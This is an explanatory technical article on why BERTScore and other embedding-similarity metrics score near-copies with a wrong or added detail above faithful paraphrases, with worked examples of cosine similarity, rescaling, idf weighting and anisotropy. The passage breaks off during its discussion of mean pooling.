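# BERTScore and other embedding-similarity metrics: why they miss small unsupported details

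## Resembling a source and being supported by it

Embedding-similarity metrics automatically score how close two texts are in meaning. A trained model turns each text into lists of numbers, and the metric measures how similar the lists are. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these metrics to grade machine translations and image captions against versions written by people. Researchers and developers later used such scores for a harder task, checking whether a summary or a chatbot's answer is supported by its source document.

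Embedding-similarity metrics usually give a high score to a text that copies its source document almost word for word but gets a date or a cause wrong. That score is often higher than the score for a correct text in different words. This happens partly because of how the scores are calculated and partly because of how models learn embeddings. Underlying both causes is the difference between resembling a document and being supported by it.

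### Tokens, vectors and cosines

Language models process text as tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a token, a sentence or a passage. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the nearest neighbours of "sweet" in one well-known set of embeddings include "honey" and "candy".

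"Near" usually means that the angle between two vectors is small. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the cosine unchanged, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to a, so their cosine is 0, and (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction from a, so their cosine is −1.

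In an earlier draft of the book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) do the same calculation with real counts from Wikipedia. They represent each word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near it. The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

Modern embeddings have hundreds of entries, and no single entry has a clear meaning. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector. BERT, the language model that gave BERTScore its name, produces contextual embeddings, which Jurafsky and Martin explain give a word a different vector in each context. "Mouse" has one vector next to "cheese" and another next to "keyboard". BERTScore matches each token of one text to the most similar token in the other and averages the cosines. The main alternative, sentence-embedding cosine, represents each whole text as a single vector and takes the cosine between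 the two.

### Why vectors displaced word counts

The candidate is the text being evaluated, and the reference is a correct version, usually written by a person, to compare it with. For years the standard way to compare the two was to count shared words. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, counts the short runs of words they have in common, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. But these metrics penalise good candidates that use different wording. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is clearly closer in meaning. A metric that compares word vectors can count "imported" as a partial match for "foreign". Zhang and colleagues also expected contextual embeddings to detect when a sentence swaps cause and effect, a change that BLEU penalises only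 mildly. There was good reason to switch to BERTScore, which agreed with human judgments better than the existing metrics did across the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems.

A source is the text that should support the candidate, such as a news article or a set of retrieved documents. Embedding-similarity metrics can be computed against a source in the same way as against a reference. *TRUE* (2022), which compares twelve ways to check factual consistency on eleven datasets, puts the source where the reference would go. Unlike a reference, which is supposed to match the candidate in content, a source may contain far more than the candidate needs to repeat.

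### One trial, three summaries

Take this source: "The trial enrolled 120 adults in Oslo in 2021. Twelve withdrew because of headaches." Here are three candidates.

- **A:** "A dozen of the 120 people in the Norwegian study dropped out with headaches."
- **B:** "The trial enrolled 120 adults in Oslo in 2021. Twelve withdrew because of seizures."
- **C:** "The trial enrolled 120 adults, mostly women, in Oslo in 2021. Twelve withdrew because of headaches."

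The source supports A but not B or C. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) suggest testing this by putting "According to the source" before a statement and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. A passes, but "According to the source, twelve withdrew because of seizures" and "According to the source, most of the adults were women" both fail.

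A passes only if the reader knows that a dozen is twelve and that Oslo is in Norway. Relying on such knowledge is normal, though sometimes contentious. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Checking the statement requires adding the times and knowing that those three films are the trilogy. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a contest in deciding whether one text follows from another, allows a statement to be established by the text and background knowledge together, but not by background knowledge alone. Knowing that Oslo is in Norway, for example, does not establish where the trial took place unless the source gives its location.

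NIST requires only that a typical reader would infer the statement to be most likely true, so A counts as supported. A stricter reader could object that a trial in Oslo might be a Danish company's study, and therefore not "Norwegian". Support is sometimes debatable in this way, but "seizures" is clearly unsupported.

### Contradicted details and added ones

B contains a contradicted detail, since the source gives a different reason for the withdrawals, while C contains an added detail, since the source doesn't give the participants' sex. Researchers call both kinds of error "hallucinations". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example of contradiction in which the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 according to the source but in 2021 according to the summary. Its example of an addition is a claim that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19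 vaccine, when the source has no information about this.

An added detail may well be true and still be unsupported. Perhaps the Oslo trial did recruit mostly women, and whoever wrote C had seen the full data. *TRUE* leaves real-world truth out of its definition of consistency, partly because people disagree about what is true and can more easily agree on what a given page contains. A candidate that repeats a source's mistake therefore counts as consistent.

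Many authors call contradicted details "intrinsic" and added ones "extrinsic", but "contradicted" and "added" are safer terms because definitions of the other two vary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) sorts errors by where their material comes from. An intrinsic error garbles terms or concepts from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material that the document lacks. B's error is arguably extrinsic by that definition, because "seizures" appears nowhere in the source, but the 2022 survey would class it as intrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for output without grounding in the model's training data, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it for output at odds with training data or reality.

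### Symmetric and graded, one-way and breakable

Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) introduced the first in a series of contests in scoring sentence similarity in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*. They distinguish similarity, which is symmetric and comes in degrees, from whether one text follows from another, which is directional and a yes-or-no judgment. For example, a car is a vehicle, but a vehicle is not necessarily a car, even though their similarity is the same in either order. Likewise, in the Oslo example, a reader can infer "Norwegian" from "Oslo" but not "Oslo" from "Norwegian".

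Cosine similarity is symmetric, since a · b equals b · a. *AWE* (2018), a paper on word embeddings for this kind of inference, concludes that a symmetric distance cannot faithfully model the logical relation between texts. BERTScore is a partial exception because its precision averages over the candidate's tokens and its recall averages over the reference's. Swapping the texts swaps precision and recall but leaves the combined score unchanged. *TRUE* reports precision, which did better in preliminary experiments. This choice makes sense because precision does not penalise a summary for leaving things out. But precision is directional only in that it matches each candidate token to its closest reference token. The cosine between "seizures" and "headaches" is the same whichever word the candidate contains.

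Grading similarity by degree causes as much trouble as treating it as symmetric. The similarity contests asked people to grade pairs of sentences from 0 to 5, and *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives the wording of each grade. A 5 means complete equivalence, a 4 means that unimportant details differ, and a 3 means that the sentences are "roughly equivalent, but some important information differs/missing". A 3 therefore covers two very different faults. A omits the year, which doesn't affect whether the source supports it, while B contains different information, which the source doesn't support. A careful grader who follows the instructions could give both the same grade.

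A text is supported only if all of its claims are. Most of the summaries in *TRUE* come from datasets with several judgments per text. For datasets that label each sentence, the paper counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence is consistent. One of its examples is a news item on the death of the American conservative Phyllis Schlafly at 92. The summary gives her age as 87 and is otherwise correct, but it counts as inconsistent. If nine of a text's ten claims are right, the average is 90%, but the text as a whole is still unsupported.

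This can seem harsh, and *TRUE* concedes that finer labels distinguishing types of error are useful. It defends the yes-or-no label on the grounds that few datasets have finer labels, and that anyone filtering out unfaithful text has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway.

### How B and C can outrank A

B repeats thirteen of the source's fourteen words in their original places. C repeats all fourteen and adds two. A shares only five words with the source ("of", "the", "120", "in" and "headaches"). A plain count of shared words would put A last by a wide margin.

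Embeddings partly fix this, since "dozen" closely matches "twelve" and "dropped out" closely matches "withdrew". But a close match still scores lower than an identical one, and A loses a little on many of its words. B loses mainly on one word, "seizures", and even that loss may be small, because headaches and seizures are both symptoms, appear in similar medical writing, and here come at the end of the same sentence. C's "mostly women" is matched with "adults", which is related in meaning. A also loses points for its omissions in any score that matches the source's words against the candidate, because nothing in A corresponds to "2021".

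None of this guarantees the wrong order. A model that handles paraphrase very well, or is unusually sensitive to medical terms, might rank A first. But a resemblance metric can work exactly as designed and still score the two unsupported candidates above A.

### Counting catches and false alarms

To turn a similarity score into a detector, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every text that falls below it. Suppose a test set holds nine texts, four with an unsupported detail (U) and five faithful (F), and a metric lines them up from least to most similar to their sources:

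U U F F U F F F U

If the detector flags the five lowest-scoring texts, it catches three of the four unsupported ones (75% coverage) and wrongly flags two of the five faithful ones (a 40% false positive rate). The last unsupported text, perhaps a near-copy like candidate B, has the highest score. Catching it means raising the threshold until the detector flags all nine texts, which brings both coverage and the false positive rate to 100%.

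AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots coverage against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the metric gives a random unsupported text a lower similarity score than a random faithful one. The line above contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. Each of the first two Us sits below all five Fs, the third sits below three and the last below none, which makes 13 correct pairs out of 20 and an AUROC of 0.65. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the metric ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. If a metric places B and C above A, it gets both pairs wrong, and its AUROC on that set is 0.

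*TRUE* reports AUROC because the usual alternative, correlation with human ratings across whole systems, shows little about how well a metric judges single texts. Plain accuracy would also mislead, because the share of consistent texts in the paper's eleven datasets ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%. On the dataset with the lowest share, a detector that flagged every text as inconsistent would be right about 90% of the time.

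AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) therefore sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 95% of known fabrications, a measure he calls coverage, and then measures how many faithful answers it also flags. Any detector can reach this target by flagging everything, which Sinha calls "operationally meaningless", so a coverage figure is of little use without the false positive rate.

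## How BERTScore is computed and how far one wrong word moves it

BERTScore averages the best-match similarity of every token, so one wrong word in a long text has little effect on the score. A faithful rewording usually lowers the score more because it changes more words.

### Vectors from a middle layer

A language model such as BERT processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it, so a token has a different vector at each layer, and BERTScore uses only one of them. Zhang and colleagues compared the layers of twelve models, mostly on translations from a 2016 contest, and picked for each model the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings. Middle layers tended to do best, and agreement dropped in the final ones. They chose layer 17 for roberta-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT that they recommend for English,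 and layer 7 for xlnet-large, which also has 24 layers.

This procedure favors layers that work well for rating whole translations. It could easily have passed over a layer that was better at distinguishing a right date from a wrong one.

Users can change the model. In *bert-score 0.3.13*, the documentation for their software, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) list about 130 supported models and recommend replacing the default, still roberta-large, with the newer deberta-xlarge-mnli. They also ask researchers to publish a settings code such as "roberta-large_L17" with their results, because BERTScores from different models are not comparable.

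### Each token takes its best match

The software first scales all vectors to length 1, which makes the cosine of two vectors equal to their dot product. It then calculates the cosine for every pair of tokens, one from each text. Each token keeps only its highest cosine, whichever token that is with. With n tokens in the candidate and m in the reference (or the source, when the task is to check support), the scores are:

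precision = (sum of the candidate tokens' highest cosines) / n

recall = (sum of the reference tokens' highest cosines) / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a set of slides, Zhang and colleagues compare the reference "the weather is cold today" with the candidate "it is freezing today". The best matches for the five reference words score 0.713, 0.515, 0.858, 0.796 and 0.913, which average to a recall of 0.759. The lowest score is for "weather", which has no real counterpart in the candidate. The best matches for the four candidate words have the same scores without the 0.515, so precision is 0.820 and F1 is 0.788. The words "is" and "today" appear in both sentences but score 0.858 and 0.913 rather than 1, because a contextual embedding also reflects the words nearby.

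That matters for a wrong word too. The second sentence of the Oslo source is "Twelve withdrew because of headaches", and candidate B's version ends in "seizures". The cosines below are made up, and each word counts as one token. The rows are the candidate's words and the columns are the source's.

| | Twelve | withdrew | because | of | headaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
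| withdrew | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| because | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| of | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| seizures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The highest cosines in the five rows are 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.85. They sum to 4.75, so precision is 0.95. The columns have the same maxima, so recall and F1 are also 0.95. An exact copy of the sentence would score 1, so B loses 0.05. "Seizures" accounts for 0.03 of that loss (its shortfall of 0.15 divided by five). The other 0.02 comes from the four unchanged words, whose vectors moved slightly because a word near them changed.

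Researchers call this way of pairing tokens greedy matching. Two tokens can share a partner, so if a candidate included "120 adults enrolled and 120 withdrew", both numbers could match the source's only "120". MoverScore, a similar metric from the same year, instead uses the best overall pairing of the two texts. Zhang and colleagues tried that kind of pairing with BERTScore's vectors, but it did not consistently improve agreement with human ratings.

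### One wrong word among n

Suppose for now that changing a word leaves all the other vectors as they were. If the right word's best match is r and the wrong word's is w, then only one term in the sum changes, and precision falls by

(r − w) / n

If a candidate has 40 tokens and replacing one correct token with a wrong one lowers that position's best-match similarity by 0.15, precision falls by 0.15/40 = 0.00375, for example from 0.950 to about 0.946.

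The correct word in the source also loses its closest match, so recall falls by a similar gap in similarity divided by m, the number of source tokens. If both texts have 40 tokens and both gaps are 0.15, then precision, recall and F1 all fall by about 0.00375. With an 800-token source, recall would fall by about 0.0002.

A wrong word can count more than once because BERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into several pieces. A wrong surname might take up three tokens, and if each had a gap of 0.15, precision would fall by 0.011. Shifts in neighbouring vectors, which the formula leaves out, usually make the fall larger. In the five-word table, they made it two thirds larger.

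### Baseline rescaling makes the fall look larger

BERTScores occupy only a small part of the cosine's range from −1 to 1. In *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post signed by three of the metric's creators, the usual range for roberta-large is given as 0.85 to 0.95. Good and bad texts therefore get similar numbers, even when the metric ranks them correctly. To make the numbers easier to read, the software can apply a linear stretch:

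rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average score of a very large number of randomly paired sentences. After rescaling, two unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones still score 1. Each combination of model, layer and language has its own baseline for each of precision, recall and F1.

How much rescaling stretches the scores depends on the baseline b, which can be calculated from a pair of published scores. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 0.9450 for a German-to-English translation system, or 0.6737 after rescaling. Solving 0.6737 = (0.9450 − b)/(1 − b) gives a baseline of about 0.831. They write that these scores came from a BERT base model, but the settings code in a footnote names roberta-large, layer 17. The sample output in the bert-score documentation supports the footnote, because it comes from roberta-large and its precision of 0.957378,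 rescaled to 0.747044, implies the same baseline.

Rescaling with this baseline multiplies every difference by 1/(1 − 0.831), or about 5.9. The fall of 0.00375 becomes 0.022. The effect of one wrong token with a gap of 0.15 depends on the candidate's length as follows:

| Tokens in the candidate | Fall in raw precision | Fall after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.00375 | 0.022 |
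| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

Rescaling doesn't make errors easier to detect. It subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same positive number, so it stretches the differences between faithful texts as much as the differences caused by errors. The order of the texts stays the same, and so does the AUROC, which depends only on that order. A threshold of 0.95 on raw precision becomes 0.70 on rescaled precision and flags the same texts.

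Rescaling also stretches scores by different amounts for different models. For translations into German, which Zhang and colleagues scored with a multilingual version of BERT, rescaling changed a precision of 0.8687 to 0.6587. That implies a baseline of about 0.615, which stretches differences by a factor of only 2.6. A fall of 0.02 in a rescaled score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was used.

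The baseline also shows that 0.15 is a high estimate of the gap. Random pairs have a precision of 0.831, so a token's best match in an unrelated sentence has an average similarity of about 0.83. If the right word matches at 0.98, replacing it with a word from an unrelated text would lower the similarity by about 0.15. A rare word might score lower than average, but a plausible error such as "seizures" for "headaches" should score higher than a random word because of how models learn embeddings.

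A measurement on real sentences also suggests that a single error lowers the score only slightly. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) used essays by non-native English speakers that several annotators had corrected independently. One annotator's corrected sentence served as the reference, and another's version was scored against it, once fully corrected and once with a single error left in. The average rescaled F1 was 0.850 without the error and 0.841 with it. This fall of 0.009 includes any change the error caused in the vectors of neighbouring words. If the paper used the software's default model for English, the fall is about 0.0015 on the raw scale.

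Most of these errors were grammatical, such as "keep" for "keeps", and a wrong fact might lower the score more. Leaving in five errors again lowered the score by only 0.009, whereas the formula would predict five times the loss for sentences of the same length. Sentences with at least five errors are probably longer on average, which would reduce the effect of each error, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

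### Added and omitted words

An added detail changes the calculation differently from a substituted one. Suppose a candidate of n tokens has precision P, and someone inserts a token whose best match is a. With the other vectors fixed, precision falls by

(P − a) / (n + 1)

The change in precision depends on how the new token's similarity score, a, compares with the candidate's average, P. If a is higher than P, precision rises. An invented detail could therefore raise the precision of a freely worded summary that scores 0.93, if the detail used words that appear elsewhere in the source.

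Recall does not penalize additions if the other tokens' vectors stay fixed. It averages over the source's tokens, and an extra candidate token only gives each of them one more possible match, so recall either rises or stays the same.

Candidate C consists of the fourteen words of the Oslo source plus "mostly women". If the copied words match at 1 and the two new ones at 0.85, precision is 15.7/16 = 0.981 and recall is 1. F1 is 0.991, so it falls by only about half as much as precision. When precision and recall are about equal, a change in only one of them changes F1 by about half as much.

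Omitting a word mainly lowers recall. Suppose the source is "The drug did not reduce headaches" and the candidate is "The drug did reduce headaches". Every word in the candidate also appears in the source, so with fixed word vectors precision would stay at 1, even though the claim is reversed. Only recall includes a term for the missing "not". Because BERTScore's vectors depend on context, the vectors of "did" and "reduce" would also change, and precision would fall somewhat.

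Zhang and colleagues give a real example of a translation that read "His car was still in the driveway" where the reference read "His car was still running in the driveway". They ranked 560 translations from most to least similar to their references, and this one came 49th by BERTScore's F1 and 299th by human ratings.

Recall is a poor way to catch such omissions when the reference is a source document, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A 40-token summary of an 800-token article leaves most of the article's tokens without a close match, so one missing "not" adds very little to the mismatch.

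The evidence for choosing between precision and recall comes from tasks where completeness mattered. In a test on shortened texts, Zhang and colleagues found that recall correlated at 0.64 with ratings of how well the meaning survived, compared with 0.36 for precision. For image captions, the correlations with human judgments were 0.888 for recall and −0.105 for precision, perhaps because the judges preferred captions that mentioned the main objects in a picture. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F1, which performed reliably across settings. Precision, however, is better suited to checking for invented details.

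### A longer source offers more partners

BERTScore scores each candidate token by its highest cosine similarity to any token in the source. If the token vectors stay fixed, a longer source only adds possible matches, so it can raise these scores, and precision with them, but not lower them.

Some of that increase is justified, because a longer source may support more of what the candidate claims. But a longer source can also raise the scores of wrong words. Suppose the Oslo source also mentioned that an earlier trial in Bergen ended after two participants had seizures. The word "seizures" in candidate B could now match the same word in that sentence, perhaps at 0.95 instead of 0.85. The gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.05, although the new sentence doesn't support the claim about Oslo. Long documents contain many names, dates and numbers, so errors that attach a real detail to the wrong event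 are especially likely to have a close match.

Recall usually falls as the source gets longer, because each new source token that the candidate doesn't cover adds a low score to the average. A longer source can therefore raise precision while lowering F1, even if the candidate and its accuracy stay the same.

Two features of the software complicate this. Adding text to the source changes the context of the words already there, so their vectors change somewhat. More importantly, models in the BERT and RoBERTa families have a length limit, and Zhang and colleagues warn in the documentation that the software cuts off anything beyond 510 tokens. A true statement based on the second half of a long report is then matched only against words in the first half, and it may score no better than an invented one.

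Splitting a long source into passages and supplying them as alternative references avoids truncation, but the software then returns only the score for the passage closest to the candidate. A faithful summary that draws on three passages gets credit for matching only one of them.

### Weighting rare words

A plain average gives "of" as much influence as "headaches". BERTScore has an option to weight tokens by inverse document frequency, or idf, which is higher for tokens that occur in fewer of the reference texts. If a token appears in c of M references, its weight is

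idf = −log(c / M)

A token that appears in every reference has a weight of 0. With weights, BERTScore multiplies each best match by its token's weight and divides the sum by the total weight instead of the number of tokens. One wrong token then lowers precision by roughly its gap times its share of the total weight. If a wrong word in a 40-token candidate weighs four times as much as each other token, its share is 4/43. A gap of 0.15 then lowers precision by 0.014, compared with 0.00375 without weights.

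The weights may change a score very little. For the weather example, Zhang and colleagues use weights of 1.27 for "the", 7.94 for "weather", 1.82 for "is", 7.90 for "cold" and 8.88 for "today". Although "weather" is the worst match and has over six times the weight of "the", weighting only lowers recall from 0.759 to 0.753, because "today" matches well and has an even higher weight.

For a token that appears in no reference, the formula would have to take the logarithm of zero. To avoid this, the original method adds one to both the number of references and the number that contain the token. modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, a later reimplementation, does the same. Unseen tokens therefore get the highest weight. With 1,000 references, an unseen token gets log(1001), or 6.9, and a token found in half of them gets 0.7.

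Idf weighting helps when the wrong word is rare, as "seizures" might be. But the weight depends only on how common a word is, so a faithful new word such as "dozen" gets the same boost if no reference contains it. Idf therefore increases the penalty for rewording as well as for errors. It also gives little weight to errors made of common words, such as a missing "not" or a year that many of the references mention. And it doesn't change the similarity between words, so a rare wrong word that matches at 0.97 still lowers the score very little.

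According to the documentation, idf weights become inaccurate or invalid when the set of references is too small. When one summary is checked against one source, for example, M is 1 and every token in the source has a weight of 0. Precision then depends entirely on the candidate's words that aren't in the source, and recall is zero divided by zero.

Evidence that idf improves the metric in general is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised recall's correlation with human judgments of image captions from 0.888 to 0.917, but for translation it helped slightly or not at all. They stopped using it by default in version 0.2.0 of their software because the improvement was inconsistent. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that BERTScore's F1 is less sensitive to idf than MoverScore is. For English, weights from randomly chosen texts worked almost as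 well as the original ones. All these results concern agreement with human ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about whether idf helps the metric catch a wrong name or date.

### Faithful rewording costs more

By the same arithmetic, candidate B, which is incorrect, can score well above candidate A, the correct summary of the Oslo trial. A has fourteen words, six of which also occur in the source (counting "the" twice). Suppose those six match at 0.97 and the other eight at 0.90. They total 13.02, for a precision of 0.93. B has thirteen words that match at about 1 and one that matches at 0.85, for a precision of 0.989. After rescaling, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.94.

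Candidates A and B both have 14 tokens, so dividing by 14 doesn't change which one scores higher. B scores higher because it loses 0.15 in total, while A loses 0.98. If each reworded token lowers the total by 0.05, four of them outweigh one wrong token that lowers it by 0.15, whether the candidates have 14 tokens or 400.

Length matters when one threshold has to work for many texts, because a single wrong detail changes the score less in a longer text. Suppose one writer rewords half of every source and another rewords a tenth. The difference between their average scores stays about the same in long texts as in short ones, because longer texts contain more reworded tokens. In a long summary, the writer's style can therefore affect the score far more than whether a date is right.

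Even professional-quality rewording can lower the score far more than one wrong word does. In two datasets that Hanna and Bojar examined, pairs of correct translations had average rescaled scores of only 0.815 and 0.587. By the calculation above, one wrong token in forty lowers the score by 0.022.

In the 560 translations that Zhang and colleagues ranked, BERTScore placed some accurate paraphrases too low and some translations with a wrong detail too high. One translation was "At the moment the men predominate among the staff", and its reference was "Currently the majority of staff are men". Human raters placed it 77th, but BERTScore placed it 525th. Another translation reported that Hungary closed its border with Serbia on Tuesday night, where the reference had Monday. BERTScore placed it 135th and human raters placed it 413th, though its clumsy word order may also have lowered its human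 ranking. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs because the rankings disagreed, so they don't show how often this happens. BLEU, which counts shared words, was even further from the human rankings, placing the two translations 553rd and 55th.

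## Why a wrong detail gets nearly the same vector as the right one

The translation that dated Hungary's border closure to Tuesday instead of Monday dropped only slightly in BERTScore's ranking. The penalty for one wrong word depends on how far its vector is from the right word's, and the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together. People use the two words in the same kinds of sentence, and each contextual vector also reflects the rest of its sentence, which is the same in both versions. Metrics that reduce a whole passage to one vector make the difference even smaller. The support for these explanations varies from mathematical proof to guesswork.

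### Words that fit the same contexts

Language models learn their vectors by predicting words from the words around them. The blank in "The office is closed on ..." could be any day of the week, so a model can treat the weekdays alike and still predict about as well. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) points out that writers can use an antonym almost anywhere they could use a synonym, so opposites also appear in similar contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes building a large graph of Turkish synonyms, adds that pairs such as hot and cold or cat and dog can score as high as true synonyms. It cites later work that found the same problem in transformers, the family of models that includes BERT.

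For older models that give each word one fixed vector, part of this is proved. Such models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result that the dot product of two words' vectors approximates

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would by chance. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues assume that the ratio of P(i, j) to P(i) × P(j) depends only on the time between the two dates. Real text fits this assumption well. From it, they prove that the months must form a closed loop and the years a smooth curve.

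In real text, the logarithm of the ratio falls off roughly exponentially with the time between the dates. In the idealised model, the cosine between two years' vectors therefore falls off in the same way:

cosine = exp(−gap / σ)

The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If σ were 25 years (an invented value), the cosine would be 0.96 for dates one year apart and 0.14 for dates 50 years apart. A slightly wrong date would be much harder to notice than a wildly wrong one, and it is also more believable.

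Filtering the training text doesn't easily remove this pattern. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months' vectors kept their arrangement. The use of many other words varies with the season, so a model can still learn each month's vector from how often the month appears with those words.

The proof covers fixed word vectors and ordered concepts such as dates. Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in text embedding models and large language models, but the proof does not extend to contextual vectors. For a wrong name or symptom, the argument relies on the more general observation that interchangeable words get similar vectors.

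### The rest of the sentence is in the vector too

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used sentences from the 2012 to 2016 similarity contests to measure how much a word's vector changes with its context in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. On average, one fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors across contexts. In every layer of BERT, words from the same sentence were more alike than randomly chosen words. ELMo showed the same effect, more strongly in its upper layers, but GPT-2 didn't.

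When only one word in a sentence changes, the context contributes nearly the same component to the vectors of the right and wrong words. Suppose the two vectors share a context part of length 3, and each adds a word part of length 1 at right angles to it. Even if the word parts have a cosine of 0, the full vectors have a cosine of 0.9. If the word parts have a cosine of 0.6, as interchangeable words might, the full cosine is 0.96.

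*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses a similar split to study weekdays in a language model. It takes excerpts that end in a weekday, replaces that last word with each of the seven days, and records the model's vector each time. The average of the seven vectors contains what the preceding text contributes to all of them, and subtracting that average from each vector leaves the part specific to that day. BERTScore doesn't subtract the shared part, so it counts towards the similarity.

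Ethayarajh's measurements show that BERT's word vectors reflect the sentence around them. We can only infer how much this hides a wrong word, because Ethayarajh compared the same word in different sentences and did not test what happens when one word in a sentence is replaced with another.

### The narrow cone and its corrections

If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. Ethayarajh found much higher averages in almost every layer of the three models. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy, and Ethayarajh described it as vectors lying in a narrow cone. It fits with the high scores that BERTScore gives to unrelated sentences, although those scores are even higher than the random-word average because BERTScore matches each token with the most similar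 one in the other sentence.

Later work has corrected the picture of a cone. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calculated each term's contribution and found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the total. The vectors may be well spread in the other dimensions. *IsoScore* (2021) criticizes some earlier estimates for using as few as 1,000 pairs out of millions of tokens. With 250,000 pairs, contextual vectors looked much more evenly spread than earlier papers had reported. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) reviews this work and reports that vectors can also be evenly spread within local clusters when the whole set is not.

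Anisotropy also varies greatly between models. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found that the average cosine between the vectors of all tokens in a model's vocabulary was 0.79 for gte-small, a compact text-search model, and 0.51 for jina-embeddings-v3. Among the six recent large language models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

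High averages don't by themselves make a metric miss errors. Suppose every vector consists of the same shared part plus its own part of a fixed length, at right angles to it. If the shared part alone gives unrelated words a cosine of 0.8, then

cosine = 0.8 + 0.2 × (cosine of the words' own parts)

Suppose all word vectors share a component that makes up 80% of their squared length. A wrong word whose remaining part has a cosine of 0.5 with the right word's scores 0.90, and a good synonym with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.98. The shared component compresses the scores but keeps their order, so it affects detection as little as baseline rescaling, which spreads the scores back out.

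Rogue dimensions could distort similarity scores more, because their values may vary for reasons unrelated to meaning. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, earlier research on fixed word vectors found that the few strongest shared directions mostly reflect how common a word is. A rare but correct synonym could then lose more similarity than a common but wrong word. Researchers have measured the high average cosines, but their role in hiding wrong details is conjecture.

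### Numbers in pieces

Tokenizers build their vocabulary from common pieces of text, without regard to numerical value. Suppose a tokenizer splits "12,500" into "12", "," and "500". Then "2,500", which is a fifth as large, and "12,499", which is smaller by only one, each share two of those three pieces. BERTScore can even choose the "500" in an unrelated number elsewhere in the source, such as "3,500", as the best match for the "500" in "12,500".

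Because of how tokenizers work, the pieces of a number don't themselves encode its size. The idea that this makes metrics miss wrong numbers is only a conjecture, because a model can still learn about size from context. Karkada and colleagues recovered the year from the vectors of words for years using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or formula fitted to a model's vectors. They also cite studies that found numbers arranged in order along curves inside large language models.

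Learning the size of numbers doesn't necessarily help a model separate a wrong year from the right one, since it places 1983 right beside 1984. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the largest components of a year's vector locate the year only roughly, and progressively smaller ones narrow it down. A probe can give the small components extra weight, but they contribute little to cosine similarity. Two neighbouring years can therefore have a cosine near 1 even when a probe can easily tell them apart.

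### Averaging a passage into one vector

Many sentence-embedding models average the token vectors of a text, a step called mean pooling. For tokens v₁ to vₙ, the passage vector is

m = (v₁ + v₂ + ... + vₙ) / n

Changing one token's vector by d changes the sum by d and the average by d/n:

m′ = m + d/n

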